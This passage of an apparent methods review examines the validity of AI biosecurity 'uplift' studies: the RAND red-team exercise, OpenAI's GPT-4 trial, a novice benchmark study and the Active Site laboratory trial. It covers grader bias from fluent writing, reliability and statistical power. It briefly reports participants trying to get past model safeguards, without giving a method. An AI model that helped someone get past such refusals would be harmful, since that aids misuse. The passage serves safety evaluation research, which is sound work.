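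Health research has similar gaps even when it doesn't use simulators. *Measures of evidence-informed decision-making competence attributes* (2020) reviewed tools that measure how well health professionals use research in their decisions. Nineteen of the measures (54%) had validity evidence from only one source, five had evidence from three and two had evidence from four. *Review on Competency Assessment Instrumentation in Computer-based Simulation* (Hjellvik, Mallam and colleagues, 2024) covered training in several professions and concluded that the assessment instruments still needed more validity evidence.

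Cizek's results also make some explanations for the imbalance less likely. Publishers of educational and psychological tests can often collect data from thousands of people at many sites, and the *Standards* were written for their field. If they also rarely study consequences, small samples and ignorance of the framework can't be the whole reason in medicine. Timing is a more general explanation. By the time a test's effects appear, its developers have finished their work, and the schools or hospitals that use it may assume someone has already checked.

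## How the five kinds of evidence apply to a randomised uplift study

Medical educators use tests to rank people or decide who passes, so each person's score has to be accurate. Researchers running an uplift study need only the average difference between two groups, so they don't need an accurate score for each participant.

An uplift study compares two groups, so the errors that matter differ from those in an exam. An examiner who takes five marks off everyone will fail some residents who should have passed, but won't change the difference between the groups in an uplift study. An examiner who favours well-written answers may do little harm in an exam where all the candidates write in much the same way. In an uplift study, where one group has an AI model to help with the writing, that preference could account for most of the difference between the groups.

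Random assignment does not protect against this, because the AI may really have raised the marks without making anyone more dangerous. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* calls a well-established effect on a badly chosen outcome "a credible answer to the wrong question". To connect the marks to a dangerous capability, researchers need validity evidence for the outcome measure.

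### The five sources in uplift terms

In an uplift study, content evidence concerns whether the tasks cover what someone would have to do to cause harm. This is harder to establish than it is for placing a central line, where doctors know the steps. Paskov and colleagues note that the threat models behind misuse studies (accounts of who might cause harm, and how) are often vague. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* describes a common complaint that benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions for AI models) miss the real bottlenecks a malicious person would face, and that researchers should run uplift studies in real laboratories instead. But an uplift study will miss the same bottlenecks if its participants answer benchmark questions.

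Response process evidence concerns both participants and graders. Researchers would want to know whether participants understood and directed the AI or just pasted in its answers. Pasting in someone else's answer is cheating in a hospital exam, but whether it matters in an uplift study depends on the claim being tested. If the claim is that a novice with AI can produce a good plan, a pasted plan counts. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* defines real uplift as raising an untrained person's skills until they can competently perform a complex technical task, and pasted text is weak evidence of that. For graders, researchers would want to know which features of an answer earned the marks.

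Internal structure evidence still includes agreement between graders, tasks and items. A trial also requires checking whether the scores have the same structure in both groups. The *Principles* give the example of a programming test that measures syntax, logic and debugging as separate skills. With AI, all three scores may reflect a single factor, whether the participant finished the task, so the same total would mean different things in the two groups.

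A treatment can also change scores on some items more than others. *Item-Level Heterogeneous Treatment Effects of Selective Serotonin Reuptake Inhibitors (SSRIs) on Depression* (2024) found this in 24 trials of antidepressants that used the same 17-item rating scale. In an uplift study, AI might raise marks for terminology and layout but not for the step where novices usually fail. The total score would rise, and researchers could see why only from the separate item scores.

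Evidence on relations with other variables would show whether the outcome measure predicts something closer to real capability. For example, it could show whether people who write better plans also do better in the laboratory. A high score on one kind of test may not carry over to another. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, notes in its account of one laboratory trial that OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. It was still unclear whether a novice could use AI to do laboratory work that they couldn't otherwise do.

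Researchers should calculate the correlation between plan quality and laboratory performance separately for each group. If AI improves both, pooling the groups will produce a correlation even if better planners within each group do no better in the laboratory. Pooling experts and novices has the same effect in medical studies.

Consequences evidence concerns what happens when people act on the result. The threshold at which a developer treats uplift as serious works like a pass mark. If it is too high, the developer may release a dangerous model without enough protection, and if it is too low, people may lose access to a useful one.

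### Why a gap between the groups does not validate the measure

An expert–novice comparison can test a measure only because researchers already know which group is more skilled. In an uplift study, they are trying to find out whether the AI group is more capable. A higher score in that group is therefore weak evidence by itself that the measure is valid, even though it resembles a successful expert–novice comparison. The AI may have made people more capable, or it may have supplied something else that raises scores. Equal scores are also hard to interpret, because the AI may not have helped or the measure may have failed to detect the help it gave.

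A true expert–novice comparison would give the same tasks, without AI, to people whose skill is already known, such as trained laboratory scientists and beginners. As in medicine, the comparison would be most informative if the scientists did no better than the beginners, since a higher score could also come from the scientists' vocabulary and practice at writing reports.

Researchers could also include a group that gets help they are confident works, such as an expert coach. If the coached group scored no higher than the control group, the measure would have failed to detect real help, so finding no difference between the AI and control groups would not be reassuring. According to Paskov and colleagues, some uplift researchers already give their control group access to human experts, but they do so to compare AI with the help people could get otherwise.

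Adding experts to the trial can still leave more than one way to interpret the scores. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), novices with AI outscored both novices with internet access and experts. AI may give novices more than expert ability, or the tasks may cover the part of expertise that AI is best at. Both explanations fit the scores, but they predict different performance by the novices on work outside the tasks.

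### How fluent writing can inflate uplift

Ackerman, Siddique and Stuart (2019), in *Transportability of Outcome Measurement Error Correction*, worked out when errors in an outcome measure will bias a trial. They were interested in trials of dietary advice, where participants report how much salt they eat. If both groups under-report by the same amount on average, the comparison between them is still correct. But people who have just been advised to eat less salt may under-report by more. In general:

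measured effect = true effect + (average error with treatment − average error without treatment)

Suppose an uplift study asks participants for a written plan and AI raises the plans' true quality by 0.3 points. AI also makes the plans more fluent, and graders unintentionally add 0.5 points for that. Plans from the control group get no such bonus. The measured uplift is:

0.3 + (0.5 − 0) = 0.8

The reported improvement is more than two and a half times the real one. A larger sample would estimate the 0.8 more precisely but wouldn't remove the bias. Keeping graders unaware of who had used AI wouldn't remove it either, because they would still be reading fluent plans. And if all the graders like fluent writing, they will agree with one another, so their agreement wouldn't reveal the bias.

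The study would find an uplift of 0.5 even if there were no real improvement. If graders instead distrust polished writing and take off 0.3 points for it, a real gain of 0.3 would not show up in the results.

In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), participants compared pairs of texts and found the human-written one more readable only about 30% of the time. This makes a fluency bonus plausible, but readers may find a text more readable without thinking its content is better.

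Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, studied 2.1 million preprints. Among recent preprints with no sign of AI assistance, those with more complex writing were more likely to be accepted by a journal or conference, but among those that a detector judged to be AI-assisted, they were less likely to be accepted. Reviewers' scores at a large machine-learning conference followed the same pattern. The scientists chose for themselves whether to use AI, and the detector makes mistakes, so this doesn't show that AI caused the reversal. It also gives no sign that complex AI prose won reviewers over. But a grader who treats complex writing as a sign of careful work could be using a rule that is roughly right for the control group and wrong for the AI group.

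Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) make a more direct comparison in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*. They recruited 43 researchers to carry out research ideas on language processing, 24 written by an AI system and 19 by human experts. Each researcher spent about 100 hours on the work. Reviewers had already judged the written ideas without knowing who wrote them, and a second set of reviewers judged the finished projects. On a ten-point scale for effectiveness, the AI's ideas averaged 6.0 before they were carried out and 4.1 afterwards, while the human ideas averaged 4.8 both times.

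The final difference could easily be due to chance, but the AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores did. Fluency may not be the reason, because reviewers of the finished projects could see experimental results and took more things into account. The study also compared AI with people, rather than people with and without AI, and it used a model from 2024. Still, in this case experts rated AI-written plans clearly higher, and that lead disappeared when other people carried the plans out.

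Researchers could try to measure graders' errors and subtract them, but Ackerman and colleagues point out that studies that check a measure against the truth usually do so only under ordinary conditions, without the treatment. A team that compared graders' marks with laboratory results for unaided plans would learn the average error in the control group, but would still have to guess the error in the AI group, where the fluency problem arises.

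### Why random error matters less

Random grading errors don't bias the difference in raw marks between groups, but they make it harder to detect. If graders are sometimes generous and sometimes harsh for reasons unrelated to AI, their errors average out within each group but make the individual marks more spread out.

Karvelis and Diaconescu (2025), in *Clarifying the reliability paradox*, show how much harder. Researchers often report a standardised effect, which is the difference between the groups divided by the standard deviation of the scores. If the test has reliability *r*, the standardised effect shrinks by a factor of √*r*. Suppose participants' true scores have a variance of 1 and AI raises them by 0.5. With a reliability of 0.5, noise adds another 1 to the variance, so the standard deviation becomes √2:

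0.5 / √2 = 0.5 × √0.5 = 0.35

The raw difference is still 0.5 points, but the required sample doubles because it is inversely proportional to the square of the standardised effect. For an 80% chance of detecting the effect, the researchers would need about 128 people in each group, compared with about 64 if the test were perfectly reliable.

Many uplift studies are smaller than that. The 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees ranged from under 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. If a study of 110 people splits them into two equal groups and its measure has a reliability of 0.5, AI would have to raise true scores by about 0.76 standard deviations for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

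The *Principles* also recommend a significance threshold of *p* < 0.005 for new claims about AI, instead of the usual 0.05. In the example above, this would raise the required sample from 128 to about 215 per group. The stricter threshold reduces the risk of reporting an effect that isn't real. In a misuse study, however, missing a real effect may be the more dangerous mistake, and small samples and noisy measures both make that mistake more likely. For researchers who want to show that an effect is small, the *Principles* suggest equivalence testing. This requires them to rule out an effect above a stated size, so failing to find an effect in a noisy study isn't enough.

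An uplift study can make up for an unreliable test by recruiting more participants, but a hospital can't make up for an unreliable exam by testing more residents, because that doesn't make any one resident's score more accurate. Ellis (2012), in *A standard for test reliability in group research*, calculates that a trial that needs 42 participants with a perfectly reliable test would need 388 if the reliability were only 0.10, which is possible but wasteful. Ellis proposes choosing the reliability that gives the most statistical power for the money, which is 1 minus the measure's share of the cost of each participant. If grading takes 20% of that cost, the researchers should aim for a reliability of 0.80. If reliability is lower than that, it is better to spend more on grading and recruit fewer people.

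A low reliability coefficient doesn't necessarily mean that the measure is noisy. If the researchers recruit very similar novices, so that the variance of their true scores is 0.25 instead of 1, the reliability falls from 0.5 to 0.2 although the noise is the same. Yet the trial needs only about 80 people per group, because the AI's effect is easier to detect when scores vary less. *The reliability paradox* describes a related pattern in psychology, where tasks that produce robust experimental effects are often poor at distinguishing between individuals.

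Agreement between raters is one of the most common kinds of evidence in medical simulation, but it is less important in an uplift study because it can't reveal an error that favours one group. It does affect how many participants the researchers need.

### What the usual validity scheme leaves out

Researchers usually sort the weaknesses of uplift studies by a scheme developed for experiments rather than for tests. In it, construct validity is whether the study's treatments, measures, participants and settings match the concepts they are meant to represent. Internal validity is whether AI access caused the difference between groups, and external validity is whether the effect would hold for other people, settings or models.

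Paskov and colleagues used this scheme to organise the problems that their 16 practitioners described in interviews in July and August 2025. They had approached 53 people, and only one of those who took part worked at an AI company. They sorted the problems into nine challenges:

| Challenge | Validity at risk |
|---|---|
| Measures cover only some routes to the real outcome | Construct |
| It is unclear what the control group should be allowed to use | Construct |
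| The people of interest are hard to recruit | External |
| Participants differ in their skill with AI, which changes over time | Internal, external |
| The AI model changes during the study | Construct, internal |
| Control participants use AI, or the groups share what they learn | Internal |
| Participants' expectations of AI affect how they perform | Internal, external |
| Secrecy keeps details out of published reports | External |
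| Results may not apply to other models or later years | External |

The scheme covers some problems that the five sources of evidence would not. One interviewee found that a model refused more requests than it had when the team designed its experiment, because the provider had updated it. Another expected control participants to cheat much more than in a drug trial, where they probably couldn't get the drug. A study could have an excellent outcome measure, supported by evidence from all five sources, and still underestimate uplift because half the control group secretly used AI.

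Much less of the scheme is about the outcome measure. Three of the nine challenges involve construct validity, but only the first is mainly about what the scores mean. The other two are about what the AI group or the control group receives. This may be partly because only half of the teams running the studies included social scientists, who are more likely to have training in measurement, while most included specialists in the subject.

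The *Principles* use the same three types of validity and add two more. The first, statistical conclusion validity, is whether the data are strong enough to support the claimed effect. The second covers transparency and whether other people can check and repeat the work. The paper turns all five into 33 guidelines for AI trials, drawing on medicine, psychology, economics and software engineering. Nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines improves research.

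This longer list covers internal structure better. It includes unreliable measures as a threat to statistical conclusion validity, a type of validity that Paskov and colleagues left out because their interviewees' problems weren't about statistical estimation. The guidelines suggest a minimum level of agreement between graders, such as an intraclass correlation above 0.70. They also warn that a measure valid in one group may not be equivalent in the other, and require researchers to test for this.

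The guidelines cover response process only in part. One recommends collecting chat logs, screen recordings, interviews and think-aloud sessions, mainly to explain how AI produces its effect. Another recommends checking during a pilot that participants understand the instructions. For graders, the guidelines recommend blinding, calibration sessions, agreement checks and monitoring for drift. These steps might not reveal that all the graders reward fluent writing, even though the same paper lists fluency as a threat. The guidelines also recommend checking the scoring rules against expert judgement, but the experts may favour fluent writing too.

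The paper's sample wording for a claim of construct validity gives "content, criterion, and/or convergent-discriminant validation" as the evidence. Convergent-discriminant validation means showing that scores correlate with other measures of the same ability and not with measures of different ones. This wording is close to the classical view, and its "and/or" lets researchers choose among the kinds of evidence, which Messick objected to.

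Response process could easily fit under construct validity, because whether graders are marking quality or fluency is a question about what the scores mean. Consequences are harder to place. One guideline covers harms to the people using the AI, such as losing skills or relying on it too much, but not the effects of acting on the study's result. Paskov and colleagues discuss those effects, warning that weak studies could create false confidence or lead to needlessly burdensome rules, but no type of validity in their scheme covers them.

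Even a perfect estimate of uplift needs a threshold before anyone can act on it. This is true even if one argues, as Popham does about tests, that a trial should only estimate an effect and that how people use the estimate is a separate matter. Suppose the true uplift is 0.3 points and a developer has decided that only 0.5 or more is serious. The *Principles* would have researchers state such a threshold in advance, which stops them from moving it after seeing the data but doesn't show that an uplift of 0.3 is safe.

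## Uplift studies scored on written plans and answers

In three well-known biology uplift studies, people wrote plans or answered questions, and researchers scored their responses. Two date from early 2024 and tested models from 2023. Newer models have long since surpassed those, so the 2024 results are weak evidence of what AI can do now. Both studies still show how researchers measured uplift and how well they supported their interpretation of the scores.

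### RAND's red-team study

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes an exercise at the research organisation RAND in which teams of three played attackers. The project team wrote four scenarios, each with an attacker, a goal and limited resources. Three teams worked on each scenario, and each team had seven weeks and up to 80 hours per person to write a plan. One team had only the internet, and the other two each also had one of two chatbots, which the report calls LLM A and LLM B.

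Four experts in biology and four in security scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). The outcome measure was the geometric mean of the biology and security scores, which is the square root of their product. It penalises a plan that is strong in one area and weak in the other. Scores of 5 and 1 give 2.2, while two scores of 3 give 3.

The plans averaged 3.30 with a chatbot and 3.52 without one, a difference that could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.64). No plan scored in the "satisfactory" range. Mouton and colleagues concluded that planning a biological attack was beyond the models of summer 2023.

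With 12 teams, the study could not rule out a sizeable effect. The published scores imply a 95% confidence interval from about 1.2 points worse with a chatbot to 0.8 points better. The report states that the sample was large enough to detect a change of about one point. But if chatbots had truly improved plans by that much, the study would have had only an even chance of detecting it, because one point is roughly the smallest observed difference that would have been significant.

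A single odd team could also change the result. In the fourth scenario, the internet-only team spent the first page of its plan disputing the premise and scored lowest of the four internet-only teams. Without that scenario, the teams with chatbots would have been nearly 0.6 points behind instead of 0.22.

The researchers read the chat logs and interviewed the teams, which showed how participants had worked. LLM A refused many detailed questions, so its teams went back to searching the internet. LLM B answered more freely, but some of its teams spent a lot of time checking its answers. This is useful response process evidence because a model that lacks the knowledge and a model that refuses to answer could produce the same scores. The model that refuses would be more worrying, since someone might find a way around the refusals.

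The report gives less evidence about how the experts arrived at their scores. They used the Delphi method, in which each expert scores the plans alone, the group discusses the reasons for the highest and lowest scores, and everyone then scores again. According to the report, the experts mostly agreed from the start and changed their scores only modestly, but it gives no agreement coefficient. It also notes that scores fell by more than half a point on average during this process, which is over twice the difference between teams with and without a chatbot. The report does not say whether the experts knew which teams had used a chatbot.

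Three extra teams, all with chatbots, provided a rough check on the measure. Two had experience of operations but little knowledge of biology or language models, and their plans ranked last and third from last out of 15. Even on the security side, which was closest to their field, they scored 3.0 and 1.25, no better than the internet-only team on the same scenario (3.0). The third team, which was skilled with language models but had no background in biology or operations, got the highest score of all.

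At face value, these results suggest that the scores did not reflect expertise in the subject, but the winning team finished late, so only four experts scored its plan and they did not discuss it. If discussion had lowered its score of 5.24 by the usual half a point, the team would have ranked below the best regular team (5.11). Mouton and colleagues attribute its success mainly to careful reading of published research.

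### OpenAI's early-warning study

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reports a trial with 50 students and 50 biology experts with doctorates and laboratory experience. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. The experts with GPT-4 used a version that did not refuse dangerous questions, while the students used the standard one.

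Biosecurity specialists at the consultancy Gryphon Scientific wrote five tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat, and a detailed rubric for each task. Each task concerned a different biological agent so that nobody would learn a complete process. As a result, nobody wrote a complete plan, so the scores can't show whether someone could make the stages fit together.

A specialist scored each answer from 1 to 10 for accuracy, completeness and innovation. A participant who missed an early step got no accuracy points for the more advanced steps in that part of the task, because in reality they could not have reached those steps. This rule was more realistic than the central-line checklist on which a trainee who let go of the guidewire scored 95%.

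GPT-4 raised average accuracy by 0.88 points for experts and 0.25 for students, and completeness by 0.82 and 0.41, respectively. None of the differences was significant after correcting for the number of comparisons, although OpenAI notes that total accuracy would have been significant if it had been the only outcome. With 25 people in each group, even an uncorrected one-sided test would need a true effect of about 0.7 standard deviations to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

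The two groups had different versions of the model, so the larger gain for experts doesn't show that expertise helps people use AI. Students had the standard version and spent some of their time trying to get around its safeguards. An automated search found refusals in about 10% of the students' conversations and 1% of the experts'.

The graders did not know who had used GPT-4, a clear improvement on the RAND report, which doesn't mention blinding. But answers written with GPT-4 tended to be longer and to include more relevant details, and OpenAI points out that people who search the internet don't always write down everything they find. The gain in completeness may partly reflect how much people wrote down, and blinding can't correct for that.

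A second expert confirmed the scores and an AI grader also checked them, but OpenAI published no figure for agreement. Such a figure would have been hard to interpret anyway, because the second expert did not score the answers independently.

The two internet-only groups also allowed an expert–novice comparison. On two of the five tasks, students with GPT-4 reached the level of experts without it, which implies that experts outscored students on those tasks when neither had GPT-4. OpenAI did not use this comparison to check the measure. It warned against comparing the groups because its students were older and more experienced than it had intended.

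OpenAI also logged the websites participants visited and the messages they sent. Some participants with access to GPT-4 never used it, while others relied on it entirely. An average for the whole group can hide a large effect on heavy users, although OpenAI argues that real attackers would also vary in how much they used the model.

To judge whether the gains mattered, OpenAI counted how many people scored at least 8 out of 10, because it considered a score close to 10 already concerning. More people reached 8 with GPT-4 on almost every task, but the differences were again not statistically significant. OpenAI acknowledged that nobody yet knew how much extra access to information would be dangerous.

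### Novices answering biology questions

Zhang and colleagues found a much larger effect with newer models. They recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments and compared their performance with and without AI on eight sets of tasks. People with AI could use several models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These models date from mid-2025 and are now also outdated.

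In the study, novices' accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to just over 17% with it. This is a large gain, roughly three and a half times the accuracy without AI. The study reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, which compares the ratio of right to wrong answers in the two conditions. Its confidence interval (2.63 to 6.87) is well above 1.

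Ten of the 57 participants answered all the questions in six of the eight sets, alternating between working with and without AI. The other 47, who had backgrounds in science or engineering, did the two sets of long design and coding tasks, usually one task each. Most of the results therefore depend on ten people, and a few unusual people among them could have influenced those results, even though the ten answered many questions. The researchers also relied on participants' own accounts of their backgrounds, and one person's notes mention past laboratory work.

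Subject specialists wrote the benchmarks, mostly before the study. In three of them, each question listed several statements, and participants got credit only if they selected every true statement and no false ones. This all-or-nothing rule makes differences look bigger. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices got 5.1% of questions right without AI and 27.7% with it. If each question had six statements and people judged each one independently, those scores would correspond to judging 61% and 81% of statements correctly.

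Both descriptions of the result are correct. All-or-nothing scoring may be more realistic if one mistake would ruin a procedure, but the statements in a question aren't necessarily steps in a procedure. AI also helped when Zhang and colleagues gave credit for nearly correct answers.

Fluent writing earns no marks on multiple-choice questions, so it can't explain most of the uplift in this study. For the tasks that needed a rubric, the researchers did not report how closely graders agreed or describe any blinding. They also did not report how consistent each participant's scores were across questions.

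Experts took some of the same tests without AI. They scored 22.2% on the virology test, compared with 5.1% for novices without AI, and 31.0% on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, compared with 10.4%. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and the novices had up to 90, so extra time can't explain the experts' higher scores. Both tests therefore distinguished experts from novices in a fair comparison.

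Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four tests where experts had also been scored. But the novices could spend at least three times as long on each question, which weakens the finding.

The AI models often did better alone than novices did with their help. On a test of molecular biology, the models scored 49% and the novices with AI scored 25%. About 80% of participants with AI asked it directly for an answer at some point, and one wrote that working on a question felt more like finding answers than learning the biology behind it. So the scores are reasonable evidence that AI helps novices give correct answers, but not that the novices became more skilled.

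This information came from notes that participants wrote after each task, which another AI model coded without knowing whether the writer had used AI. Such notes are valuable response process evidence, but they do not fully support some of the conclusions drawn from them. Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of participants gave no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. The suggested topics for the notes did not include safeguards, so some participants may have had trouble and not mentioned it.

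The longest task, a virology design exercise of up to 13 hours, showed no uplift. Participants averaged 58% without AI and 53% with it, which was not a significant difference. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper, and they suggest that this left AI with less to contribute. They had also accidentally left out an instruction that accounted for three of the ten marking criteria in one part. The results don't show whether AI helps less with extended design work than with short questions, or whether the control group already had the help that AI would have provided.

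### A trial that compared two AI models

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a small trial comparing two open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Twenty novices had five hours to write plans, ten with the company's new Beam model and ten with Kimi K3, an existing model. The company and outside experts built a rubric with 14 weighted indicators for scoring the plans, and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

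This design measures how much more Beam helps than a model people can already get, not how much more it helps than the internet. If Kimi K3 already gave novices substantial help, Beam could give them just as much and still show no uplift. But because everyone had an AI model, Reflection AI could hide which one it was, so people's expectations of a particular model were less likely to affect how they worked. Zhang and colleagues could not do this, because there is no convincing placebo for AI.

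A trial with ten people in each group has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is about 1.3 standard deviations or more. A non-significant result from a trial this small is therefore weak evidence that the two models give similar help.

The same report shows that the models in earlier studies have quickly become outdated. The 13 open-weight models in the report scored between 48% and 61% on a text-only version of the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test. The models that Zhang and colleagues tested averaged 41%, although the questions weren't identical.

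### From a written plan to a working result

Graders of a written plan predict whether it would work, but none of these studies tested those predictions. Anthropic has run planning trials with novices, and *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* describes Amazon's four-domain study, in which experts gave percentage chances of success. We can check a weather forecaster by counting how often it rains on days given a 70% chance of rain. Nobody can check predictions about an attack that way, so we don't know whether plans with higher scores would succeed more often.

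Written tests could exaggerate uplift or miss some of it. A sound plan may fail because its author can't perform a delicate step or doesn't notice a contaminated sample, and a flawed plan may succeed because people correct mistakes as they go along. AI might be especially helpful with those corrections, by explaining why an experiment failed, but people who only write plans have no failed experiment to ask about.

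Participants' confidence is also a poor guide to whether their answers are correct. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, people who said they were 100% confident in an answer were right about 45% of the time with AI and 35% without it.

The researchers acknowledge this gap. Mouton and colleagues borrow the computer scientist Andrew Ng's point that planning how to win an Olympic medal is very different from winning one. OpenAI states that its tasks measured access to information, not the physical work. Zhang and colleagues call the step from digital tasks to laboratory work an urgent open question.

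The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) compares the 4.16 figure with the laboratory trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), which found no significant improvement in novices' ability to complete practical tasks. The review suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work. The contrast is a good reason not to treat the written scores as a measure of laboratory ability, though it doesn't prove that they were misleading, because the two studies had different participants and tasks.

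Cybersecurity researchers can get closer to the real task because people can attack a practice system without harming anyone. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* reports a trial, run from September 2025 to January 2026, in which 157 participants attempted cybersecurity challenges instead of describing how they would approach them.

The table gives evidence profiles for the three main biology studies. As in Cook and colleagues' review, an entry counts as "data reported" if there is at least one relevant finding, however weak. Having specialists write the tasks counts as a procedure. All the response process data are about participants, and none of the studies analysed why graders gave the marks they did.

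| Source of evidence | Mouton and colleagues | OpenAI | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Procedure described only: the project team wrote the scenarios | Procedure described only: biosecurity specialists wrote the tasks and rubrics | Procedure described only: specialists wrote the benchmarks |
| Response process | Data reported: chat logs and interviews | Data reported: messages, websites visited and refusals | Data reported: coded notes and use of the models |
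| Internal structure | Procedure described only: experts discussed their scores and agreement is described in words | Procedure described only: a second expert and an AI grader checked the scores | Not reported |
| Relations with other variables | Data reported: three teams with different backgrounds, but no comparison with carrying out a plan | Data reported: experts and students, but no comparison with carrying out a task | Data reported: expert scores and participants' confidence, but no comparison with laboratory work |
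| Consequences | Not reported | Procedure described only: a threshold of 8 out of 10 for concern | Not reported |

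## Uplift studies carried out in a laboratory

In a laboratory uplift study, participants have to make something, and researchers can use instruments such as cell counters to check whether it worked, so fluent writing does not raise a participant's score. These studies take months to prepare and run, so there are few of them. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public one at the time, which the nonprofit Active Site ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025.

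### The Active Site trial

The team recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Everyone took a four-hour course on using AI. The team then randomly assigned 76 people to work with the internet alone and 77 to work with the internet and any current model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests, and newer models, including GPT-5, became available during the trial. Firewalls blocked AI tools for the internet-only group, and nobody in either group could use email or messaging to ask for help.

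Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. They attempted five tasks: measuring out tiny volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring a quantity of RNA. The cell, DNA and virus tasks were the core of the trial because they represent the main steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence. The team told participants what to achieve, but participants had to find their own methods and choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked.

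Participants submitted their samples under secret codes. Two couriers, who knew the groups but took no part in the assessment, collected the samples, and the team intermixed the two groups' samples before testing. Staff who did not know the groups then counted living cells, sequenced DNA and measured the amount of virus. Instruments also make errors, but there was no reason to expect these errors to favour one group.

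The success rates below come from the paper and from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a plain-language summary.

| Task | Internet and AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks (main outcome) | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
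| Measuring liquids | 82% | 78% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |

On the main outcome, the AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut that rate by three quarters or more than doubled it.

None of the differences on single tasks was significant either, though the difference in growing cells came close to significance (*p* = 0.059, on a test that looked only for improvement). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% of the AI group and 63% of the internet group succeeded at this task, a significant difference (*p* = 0.025). That comparison is weaker than it looks because attendance came after random assignment, so AI may have affected who kept attending, and because the team did not correct for testing several tasks. The AI group also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner on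 average.

The trial had little power because few people finished. Based on pilot work, Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Five people succeeded in the internet group and four in the AI group, which would have needed about 13 successes for a significant result. The team calculated that the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

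### Progress through the steps

When nearly everyone fails, a pass/fail outcome can't distinguish someone who never started from someone who failed at the last step. The team therefore divided the four main tasks into 22 steps and recorded how far each person got. The AI group had a higher completion rate on every step except the last step of assembling DNA, or 21 of the 22 (Active Site's summary gives 16 of 17). The team estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further.

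These 21 results depend on one another, because someone who gets past the first step is counted again at each later step they reach. A group that was better at getting started could stay ahead at every later step without further help from AI. The steps also include reporting that one has begun and asking for materials, which require little skill. Still, keeping more people from giving up at the outset could matter a great deal if some of them would eventually succeed.

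After seeing the main result, Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in a statistical model. They allowed for differences in people's overall skill and assumed that AI's effects on the tasks were related, so results on the easier tasks informed the estimates for the harder ones. They estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.4, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62 (if the model is right, the effect has a 95% probability of being in this range).

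For the three core tasks together, the same statistical model gave a ratio of 1.32, although the observed ratio was 0.79. Only nine people completed all three, so the observed ratio contained very little information and the model relied heavily on the other results. This is sensible if AI helps with different tasks to a similar degree, but less so if it helps people grow cells and gives them bad advice on assembling DNA, as the chat logs suggest it did. The upper limit is probably the most useful part of the estimate, because it shows that AI models from mid-2025 are unlikely to have multiplied novices' success on a typical task by more than about 2.6.

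### What the participants did

Hong and colleagues collected chat logs, search histories, laboratory notebooks and surveys. People with AI sent it an average of 23 messages a day, and 60% of them uploaded images at least once. Yet both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Between the second and the last week, people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while people with AI became less convinced that it had. The two groups gave similar answers to a standard questionnaire on effort and frustration, so AI users don't seem to have become less convinced simply because they found the work harder.

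The team also asked the internet group whether they had used AI. Two people said once, two said occasionally, 65 said never, and seven did not answer. Excluding the four who reported using it did not change the conclusions. Some participants may not have admitted to breaking the rules, but the firewalls make widespread cheating unlikely, at least during sessions.

The notebooks were especially valuable. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the AI group's records on the DNA task. According to the original analysis, 60 people had requested materials, 56 of them the right ones, but only 12 completed the task. It looked as though almost everyone knew what to use but most then failed at the bench.

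Many of the 56 had asked for several pieces of DNA, only some of which were right. The notebooks showed that 27 of the 60 had used a wrong combination in their last attempt, and another four had used the right pieces with the wrong method. That left 29 who could have succeeded. Of those, 12 did, or 41%, about twice the 21% that the original count implied.

So one of the 22 steps had partly measured how many things people asked for. The chat logs showed that the AI models had often given wrong advice about what to use, which is a fault in the models rather than in the novices' manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues point out that nobody can know whether the people with the wrong materials would have managed the bench work. Those people may have been less careful in general, in which case 41% is too high. Finding out whether AI caused the mistakes or just failed to prevent them would also require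 the same count for the internet group.

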